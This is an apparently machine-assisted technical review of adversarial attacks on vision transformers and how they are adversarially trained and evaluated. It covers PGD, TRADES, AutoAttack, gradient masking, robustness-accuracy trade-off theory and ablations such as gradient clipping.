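# Adversarial training of vision transformers: stable training and decision-boundary objectives

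## How vision transformers are attacked, adversarially trained and tested

An image classifier that labels almost every ordinary photograph correctly will often fail when an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice, chosen to increase the classifier's error. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by generating such examples against the current model throughout training and fitting the model on them.

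Researchers developed adversarial training mostly on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image. Vision transformers (ViTs) instead cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Adversarial training of a ViT can fail outright, or fit the training data too poorly or too closely, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Some remedies keep training stable. Others change the loss so that the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, lies further from the data.

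### From pixels to a class

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the vision transformer by feeding image patches to a standard language-model architecture with as few changes as possible. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, split into patches of 16 × 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A trainable matrix turns each list into a vector, the patch embedding, which in ViT-Base also has 768 entries. The model adds a learned position vector to each embedding and puts another learned vector, the class token, at the front, so 197 vectors enter the first block.

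ViT-Base has 12 blocks, and each one does two things in turn. Self-attention mixes information between patches. From every vector the model computes a query, a key and a value; the match between one patch's query and another's key sets how much of the other's value flows in. Twelve "heads" do this in parallel with different weights. After that a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each vector on its own. Written out for block $\ell$, with LN for a normalisation of each vector and MSA for multi-head self-attention:

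$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

The terms after the plus signs are the residual path, which carries each stage's input forward so that the stage only adds a correction to it. After the last block, a linear layer maps the class token to one score, or logit, per class. The model predicts the class with the highest logit.

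Every operation in this chain has a derivative, so an attacker can use backpropagation to work out how to change the pixels, just as a developer uses it to work out how to change the weights.

A CNN has locality built into each layer, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained only on ImageNet, without strong regularisation, were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable CNNs. After pre-training on 14 to 300 million images, they matched or beat the CNNs. Much adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, a far smaller set of 32 × 32-pixel images in ten classes, for which researchers usually shrink the patches to 4 × 4. Two ViT variants are common in this literature. DeiT keeps the ViT design but trains it with heavier data augmentation or with a CNN as teacher, and Swin confines self-attention to local windows that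 shift between layers.

### The attack

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and what they know. The attacker is usually limited to an l-infinity ball, meaning they may change each pixel value by at most a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and the result must still be a valid image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, or eight levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. In the white-box setting, the attacker also knows the model's architecture and all its weights.

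Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both training and testing. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, normally cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class $y$), $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ for the step size. The operator $\Pi$ pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. Because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step.

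On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that starts from a random point and takes seven steps of 2 levels, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels in total. A pixel with an original value of 120 can therefore range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 127 and the gradient there is positive, the first step raises it to 129, which is outside the range, so the projection returns it to 128. The other pixels have also moved, so the gradient at this pixel may now be negative, in which case the second step lowers it to 126. The attack updates all 3,072 values of the image at once in this way.

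A cheaper relative, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of length $\epsilon$.

### The training objective

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the fitting problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation $\delta$ of each image under the current weights, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, the developer freezes the weights, runs PGD on a batch, and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. With seven attack steps per update, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as normal training. Some methods keep this loop but change the loss. TRADES, for instance, adds a penalty to the clean loss for the difference between clean and adversarial predictions.

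Both problems are hard to optimise, so it is not obvious that this procedure should work. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. They acknowledged that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for their networks and that PGD only approximates the worst case. Their better evidence came from an experiment in which they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around an image and found that the final losses clustered tightly.

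Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under 20-step PGD (PGD-20). A network of the same family reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, which suggests that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by roughly 8 percentage points.

### Decision boundary and margin

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest decision boundary. For example, suppose a linear classifier assigns one class when the score $3x_1 - x_2$ is above zero and the other when it is below. The input (0.3, 0.5) has a score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to $r$ lowers the score most by decreasing $x_1$ and increasing $x_2$ by $r$, which reduces it by $3r + r = 4r$. The score reaches zero when $r$ = 0.4/4 = 0.1, at the point (0.2, 0.6), so the l-infinity margin is 0.1. An attack with a budget of 8/255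 can lower the score only to about 0.27, which does not change the predicted class.

The divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, which explains why images are so easy to attack. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights of only 0.01 each, the sum is 30.72. The same score of 0.4 then has a margin of 0.013, less than half the budget.

A deep network has no such formula, so researchers estimate its margins by attacking it. A successful attack within the budget proves that the margin is smaller than the budget, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better one might have succeeded. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under a named attack, is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack within the budget. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is a lower bound on the boundary error, which is the share of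 images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within the budget of a boundary. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the boundary error is at least 41.5% of the test set.

### Four ways a run goes wrong

Researchers describe adversarial training as unstable when quite different things have happened, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

The crudest failure is training collapse, in which gradients explode and accuracy drops to chance, or 10% with ten classes. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) saw this in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* with both a ViT and a DeiT when they left out gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set length.

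Underfitting means that the model cannot fit even the adversarial examples it trains on. When Mo and colleagues trained a ViT on CIFAR-10 from random weights, its robust accuracy on the training images stayed at about 30%. Extreme underfitting can look like collapse. The smallest CNNs of Mądry and colleagues ended up predicting one fixed class for every input, though the same networks could learn from clean images. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to a lack of capacity. Final accuracy alone cannot distinguish underfitting from collapse, so one also has to look at the gradient norms.

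In robust overfitting, robust accuracy falls on test data while still rising on the training set. Mo and colleagues doubled training from 40 to 80 epochs (passes through the data) and found no benefit for a ViT or a Swin, and possibly some harm. This is consistent with robust overfitting but does not establish it, since a lower final score could have other causes.

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of single-step training in which a model trained on FGSM examples learns to classify those examples but remains defenceless against stronger attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports training a ViT with a fast FGSM procedure designed to reduce this problem, but the model's test accuracy under PGD stayed near zero. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists catastrophic overfitting among the field's four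 main practical challenges.

### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

PGD can miss adversarial examples. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced this partly to the fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss.

Scaling up a classifier's logits can make PGD on the cross-entropy loss fail without changing any prediction. If the correct class leads its only rival by 2 logits, the rival has a probability of about 12%. Multiplying all logits by 100 increases the lead to 200 and reduces the rival's probability to around $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss then vanishes too, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

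AutoAttack, their answer, combines four attacks and needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR uses the same scheme with a loss that divides the gap between the correct logit and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Rescaling cancels out. AutoAttack runs a targeted version that tries nine wrong classes in turn.
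- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.
- Square Attack searches at random and uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under all four attacks. Mądry and colleagues' model lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the other models that held up best also used variations of adversarial training.

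Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test, and stronger attacks sometimes beat it. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists each defence's AutoAttack accuracy next to its best known accuracy (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

### Gradient masking

The rescaled logits are a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients do not lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. One of their tools, BPDA, runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass but replaces a non-differentiable part with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

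They also gave five warning signs that an attack is not working properly: a one-step attack beats an iterative one; an attack without access to the model's gradients beats one with access; an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero; random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none; and a much larger budget does not produce more successes. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's evaluation shows the second sign. The gradient-free Square Attack cut its accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack left it at 32.34%.

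A defense can show none of these five signs and still obfuscate gradients, as Athalye and colleagues noted when they proposed them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the field had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test.

### Which numbers can be compared

Two robust accuracies are comparable only if they were measured on the same dataset, with the same perturbation budget and attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under PGD-20, so an equally robust network could appear 10 points better if it were tested with a weaker attack. The dataset matters at least as much. In Croce and Hein's results, models from one research group had a robust accuracy of 49.25% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but only 27.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, even though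 the budget was half as large.

Evaluation details can also mislead. Some researchers report the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack, while others count only the images it classified correctly before the attack. Many ImageNet evaluations use 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

### The 2021 studies of normally trained transformers

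Early on, there was some hope that transformers might be robust without adversarial training. Shao and colleagues attacked publicly available ImageNet models that had gone through ordinary training only. Some of their results, in per cent:

| Model | Clean | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
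| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 55.1 | 46.6 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Swin-S/4 | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d (CNN) | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet18 (CNN) | 70.0 | 24.9 | 14.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

At a budget of 0.001, the plain ViTs were much more robust than the CNNs, even at equal clean accuracy. Shao and colleagues attributed this to ViTs relying less on fine, high-frequency patterns. But 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, and the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is nearly 16 times larger. The advantage had disappeared by a budget of 0.01. In the Swin row, the model looks clearly more robust than ResNet18 under PGD but clearly less robust under AutoAttack, which is a good reason to test with AutoAttack.

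Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked vision transformers with large perturbation budgets, 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet. FGSM left the CIFAR-10 transformers with 38% to 56% accuracy on images they had classified correctly before the attack. APGD reduced every transformer's accuracy to 0% on both datasets. The researchers also ran BPDA in case masked gradients in the self-attention layers were protecting the models, but APGD had already left no robustness for masking to explain.

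Shao and colleagues also made a first attempt at adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the TRADES loss, their ViT reached 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.3% for a large CNN, WideResNet-34-10. Clean accuracy was 85.0% for the ViT and 81.6% for the CNN. The ViT's ImageNet pre-training may well have contributed to this difference. They trained for only 20 epochs to reduce computation, so these results are a baseline and only weak evidence about which architecture is better.

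## What theory says about boundaries, accuracy and overfitting

The TRADES loss that Shao and colleagues used for their transformer comes from a mathematical argument about decision boundaries. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts, then looked for a loss that would reduce both.

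### Splitting the robust error

A classifier makes a robust error on an input $x$ if it mislabels any point that the attacker can reach within the budget $\epsilon$. Either it already mislabels $x$ itself, which is a natural error, or it labels $x$ correctly and the input counts towards the boundary error. The two shares therefore add up:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

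For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, boundary error made up more than three quarters of the robust error under PGD-20.

Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a label that alternates every $\epsilon$. A classifier that matches these labels exactly has no natural error, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time but has no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%.

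### From error shares to a trainable loss

An error share counts each image as either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient for training. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced both shares with smooth upper bounds. They considered two classes, with a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and a score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the predicted class. A surrogate loss $\phi$ replaces the error count. One example is the logistic loss, $\phi(a) = \log_2(1+e^{-a})$, which equals 1 at $a = 0$ and grows as $a$ becomes more negative.

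For the natural error, they relied on an existing result about classification-calibrated losses. A loss is classification-calibrated if favoring the less likely class always gives a strictly higher average loss. With such a loss, when the average surrogate loss $R_\phi$ is close to its minimum $R^*_\phi$, the natural error is also close to its minimum $R^*_{\mathrm{nat}}$, and an increasing function $\psi^{-1}$ relates the two gaps.

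The boundary error takes one more step. If a boundary lies within reach of $x$, the attacker can find a point $x'$ where the score is zero or has the opposite sign. The product $f(x)f(x')$ is then zero or negative, so $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ is at least 1 for any positive $\lambda$. The largest value of this term within the budget is thus at least 1 for every image that contributes to the boundary error. Adding the two bounds gives

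$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)$$

The last term compares two predictions and never uses the label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

This bound holds for any data distribution and any score function, but it assumes two classes, averages over the whole distribution instead of a finite training set, and an attacker who finds the exact maximum. Zhang and colleagues proved that no tighter bound holds for all distributions, though this one may still be loose on a particular dataset. They tested it on the handwritten digits 1 and 3 from MNIST and considered it tight because the two sides differed by less than 0.007. However, the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the robust error.

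The loss that developers actually minimise departs further from the theorem. Zhang and colleagues dropped $\psi^{-1}$ and let $\lambda$ absorb its effect, switched to cross-entropy to handle many classes, and approximated the maximum with PGD. Later work usually writes the second term as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. With $\beta = 1/\lambda$, the loss for one image is

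$$-\log p(y\,|\,x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)$$

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the two predictions in the opposite order, and Zhang and colleagues allow either order. The penalty reaches its minimum of zero on the clean image. Its gradient is also zero there, so the attack has to start from a slightly shifted copy.

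Suppose a model gives the clean image probabilities of (0.8, 0.2), with the correct class first, and the adversarial image (0.55, 0.45). The clean loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.55) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.300 − 0.162 = 0.138. With $\beta$ = 6, the total is 0.223 + 6 × 0.138, or about 1.05. The penalty makes up nearly four fifths of the total, even though the model still classifies the adversarial image correctly. Swapping the two predictions in the divergence would raise it to 0.159 and the total to about 1.18.

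### What changing beta does

At $\beta$ = 1, the same image has a loss of 0.36. A model that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every input has a loss of 0.693 at any $\beta$, because an attack cannot change its output. On this one image, the constant model has the lower loss once $\beta$ exceeds about 3.4. The striped example behaves the same way. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the best solution approaches the classifier that always outputs "positive", and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the accurate but fragile classifier.

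Zhang and colleagues trained a small CNN, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ and tested it with PGD-20 at a budget of 0.031. Some of the results, in per cent:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Going from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, an easier task, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

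### The argument that accuracy and robustness conflict

The conflict can also arise in a less contrived setting than the striped example. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. The first feature matches the label with probability $p$, for example 95%. Each of the $d$ other features is Gaussian noise with variance 1, shifted by a tiny amount $\eta$ towards the label.

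With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, one of these weak features predicts the label only slightly better than chance. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 shifts that mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. A change of 0.06 is too small to flip the sign of the first feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

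Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier. A classifier with a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$ against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$. When $p$ = 0.95, this bound is $19\delta$, so a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. To exceed 95% on clean data, a classifier has to follow the weak features instead of the first feature when they disagree, and the attacker can always make them disagree. More data would not remove the trade-off, because it comes from the distribution itself.

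Their experiments on real images are compatible with this. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when the training set was very small, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when the training set was large.

### The reply that image classes are far apart

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack on the toy distribution does not produce proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, the 10,000 weak features favour the wrong label after the attack by odds of about $e^{18}$, or 66 million to one, while the first feature favours the right label by only 19 to one. Even an ideal observer who knew the distribution would choose the wrong label, because the attacker has effectively turned the input into a member of the other class.

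*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an attacker could make real images of different classes coincide. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can do this only if the two images are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, so the paper measures the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class.

| Dataset | $2\epsilon$ at the usual budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
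|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in the last two datasets. Apart from those, no two images of different classes came close enough.

Yang and colleagues then proved that separation between classes is sufficient for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the closest possible member. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least $2r$ from every other class. Changing the image by less than $r$ changes each of these distances by less than $r$, so the cats remain closest. This classifier therefore makes no clean or robust errors at any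 budget below $r$. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

I would conclude only that a perfect classifier exists if the separation holds for all possible images, which doesn't show how to learn it.

The construction requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. The separation is also a weak condition. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.212 means that two images differ by 54 brightness levels in at least one of their 3,072 values, and most pairs of photographs would differ by at least that much whether or not they share a class. Finding a robust classifier can be hard even when one exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which enough data would identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm that works from statistical averages of the data can find it.

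Yang and colleagues' training runs fit the idea that learning is the bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained CNN correctly classified 93% of training images under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 44% of test images. TRADES with $\beta$ = 6 had a similar gap, 91% against 49%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the TRADES model's robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy at about 85%. Dropout did not improve robust accuracy for plain adversarial training. Ordinary training reached 93.8% clean accuracy, so better generalisation recovered very little of the clean accuracy lost to robust training.

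More recent theory shows that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is limited for sufficiently flexible classifiers. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that the robust classifier's boundary lies within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the most accurate classifier's boundary, or of order $\epsilon$ if the most accurate boundary is regular enough. The loss of accuracy then depends on how many images lie between the two boundaries. However, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that a classifier needs surplus parameters to fit its training data and still keep its boundary at a distance from that data.

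### When overfitting is harmless

In CNNs, robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation budget grows. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows a much milder effect on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 than at larger budgets up to 8/255. There is no agreed explanation. *PRBench* (2025) highlights an analysis in which the worst-case loss is less smooth than the ordinary loss, which adds a term to the bound on generalisation error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the surrogate loss, which is an upper bound on the error. Minimising this bound makes sense when training the model, but an attack that maximises it may not cause any errors. Training against an attack that directly targets the classification margin reportedly eliminated robust overfitting.

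A model can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and still do well on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) worked out when this can occur in an adversarially trained transformer.

Their artificial images consist of $M$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers. One patch carries the signal, which is a fixed vector $\mu_+$ for one class and $\mu_-$ for the other. The two signals have the same length $\|\mu\|$ and are at right angles to each other. All other patches contain Gaussian noise at right angles to both signals. The signal-to-noise ratio is

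$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$ is the typical length of a noise patch. The attacker may move every patch by a Euclidean distance of up to $\tau$.

The simplified transformer has one self-attention layer followed by a fixed linear output:

$$f(X) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\big(x_l^\top W_Q W_K^\top X^\top\big)\, X W_V w_O$$

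Training changes the query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The outcome depends on the budget $\tau$, the number of training images $N$ and the hidden dimension $d_h$ of the queries and keys:

| Budget per patch | Attention | Condition on the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the order of $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$ | Focuses on the signal patch | $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ above a constant | Benign overfitting |
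| Larger, up to the order of $\|\mu\|$ | Stays uniform | $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ above the order of 1/(target training loss) | Benign overfitting, but training takes $M$ times longer |
| $\|\mu\|$ or more | Makes no difference | None is sufficient | Robust error of at least 25% for any classifier |

Under a small perturbation budget, training proceeds much as it does on clean images. As the value matrix aligns with the signal, the gradient towards attending to the signal patch grows stronger, which speeds up the alignment. Under the condition on the data, halving the SNR requires four times as many training images.

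With a moderate budget, the attacker can cancel the difference between signal and noise in the attention updates. Every attention weight then stays near $1/M$, and the formula reduces to $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i x_i^\top W_V w_O$, a linear function of the patches. This linear model can still learn the signal, but it needs cleaner data or more of it. For a target training loss of 0.01, $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ must be on the order of 100.

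In both of these regimes, the theorem limits the robust test error to

$$\exp\!\big(-C\, d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2\,(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2\big)$$

for some constant $C$. Setting $\tau$ to zero gives the bound on clean error. If that is one in 100 million, a budget of $0.2\|\mu\|$ weakens it to about eight in a million.

Large budgets fail because the classes are no longer far enough apart, as Yang and colleagues identified. The two signals are $\sqrt{2}\|\mu\|$ apart, so an attacker with a budget of about $0.71\|\mu\|$ can move both to their midpoint, where no classifier can distinguish them. The moderate regime must therefore end before $\|\mu\|$, which is consistent with the theorem because it does not specify the constant.

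### The experiments on the simplified transformer

Zhang, Ding and colleagues first trained the simplified model on 2 to 22 artificial images, with an SNR between 0.16 and 16 and a budget of $0.05\|\mu\|$. Test accuracy switched from low to high along a curve of constant $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$, as the theorem predicts. This match is their most specific evidence, although they tested each model on only 100 images.

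A second experiment, with 25 training images of two patches each, compared three perturbation budgets. At $0.02\|\mu\|$, attention concentrated on the signal patch and the training loss fell to nearly zero. At $0.1\|\mu\|$, the loss fell more slowly, attention stayed spread out, and the value matrix grew the most. These results match the first two regimes well.

The loss did not fall at a budget of $0.5\|\mu\|$. Zhang, Ding and colleagues attribute this to their impossibility result, but that result only covers budgets of $\|\mu\|$ or more. The linear model's robustness limit is a more likely explanation. An attacker can shift all $M$ patches while only one carries the signal, so a linear model with uniform attention can withstand a budget of at most $\|\mu\|/(\sqrt{2}M)$. For two patches, that is about $0.35\|\mu\|$, which is below $0.5\|\mu\|$.

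The researchers also ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to the images to control the signal-to-noise ratio. Clean and robust accuracy rose with more training images and less noise, including under APGD. Almost any theory of learning would predict that, so these experiments offer much weaker support. The same holds for their test on a pre-trained ViT-Base, where they trained only the query, key and value matrices of the last attention layer.

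### How far this is from a full-size transformer

The simplified model has a single attention layer and lacks the MLPs, residual paths, normalisation and position vectors of ViT-Base. Zhang, Ding and colleagues argue that their result extends to several attention heads, but they do not extend it to several layers. The theory therefore does not cover training collapse in deep networks.

The data model is just as restrictive. Every image of a class contains the same noiseless signal in a single patch. A real dog covers many patches and looks different in each photograph. Nobody has a way to measure $\|\mu\|$ for dogs, so the paper's advice to keep the budget below the order of $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$ is hard to apply. The analysis also treats the number of patches as a constant, while a standard ViT has 196. With that many patches and uniform attention, the linear model's limit would be about $0.004\|\mu\|$.

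The theorem also requires an extremely wide model. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with 22 training images and a target loss of 0.01, the hidden dimension must be nearly 5 million and the patch vectors millions of times longer than that. The experiments used a hidden dimension of 128 and patch vectors of length 1,024. Their agreement with the theory on artificial data suggests that the conditions are stricter than necessary, but the proof does not cover those experiments, let alone ViT-Base, whose patches have 768 numbers.

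The theorem also assumes full-batch gradient descent from very small random weights, against an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation. Perturbation budgets must also be converted to Euclidean length. A change of 4/255 to every value in a 768-number patch has a Euclidean length of 0.43, about 28 times the change to any single value. Other theory on adversarially trained transformers is even further from image classification. For example, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models without softmax attention that learn a task from examples in their input.

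## Ablation experiments on what keeps training from failing

Most of what researchers know about preventing training collapse in deep transformers comes from ablation experiments, in which they retrain the same model, changing one setting at a time. In 2022, Mo and colleagues published the first broad set of these experiments for adversarially trained transformers, and it remains a useful baseline.

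### The baseline set-up

Mo and colleagues worked mainly with ViT-B and Swin-B and added the smaller DeiT-S for some tests. They used two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with higher-resolution images than CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on both.

In the standard run, the model starts with weights from ordinary training on ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes and 1.2 million images). It is then adversarially trained for 40 epochs against ten-step PGD with a step size of 2/255. The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.1, which drops by a factor of ten at epochs 36 and 38. The only data augmentation is random cropping and flipping.

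Mo and colleagues gave no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of a small difference is due to chance. Their Imagenette scores differ by multiples of 0.2 points, which implies a test set of 500 images and a sampling error of about ±4 points for an accuracy near 65%.

### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient $g$ before the optimiser updates the weights:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

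Mo and colleagues set the limit $c$ to 1, so clipping multiplies a gradient of length 50 by 0.02, which reduces its length to 1 and preserves its direction. A gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring momentum and weight decay, the clipped gradient moves the weights by 0.1, while the original gradient would have moved them by 5.

The results with and without clipping, in per cent:

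| Model | Clipping | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Yes | 85.53 | 48.33 | 91.40 | 64.20 |
| ViT-B | No | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| DeiT-S | Yes | 84.13 | 47.26 | 90.40 | 60.20 |
| DeiT-S | No | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Swin-B | Yes | 83.75 | 45.28 | 95.60 | 74.00 |
| Swin-B | No | 82.42 | 44.90 | 95.00 | 73.00 |
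| ResNet50 (CNN) | Yes | 83.14 | 49.19 | 93.60 | 61.00 |
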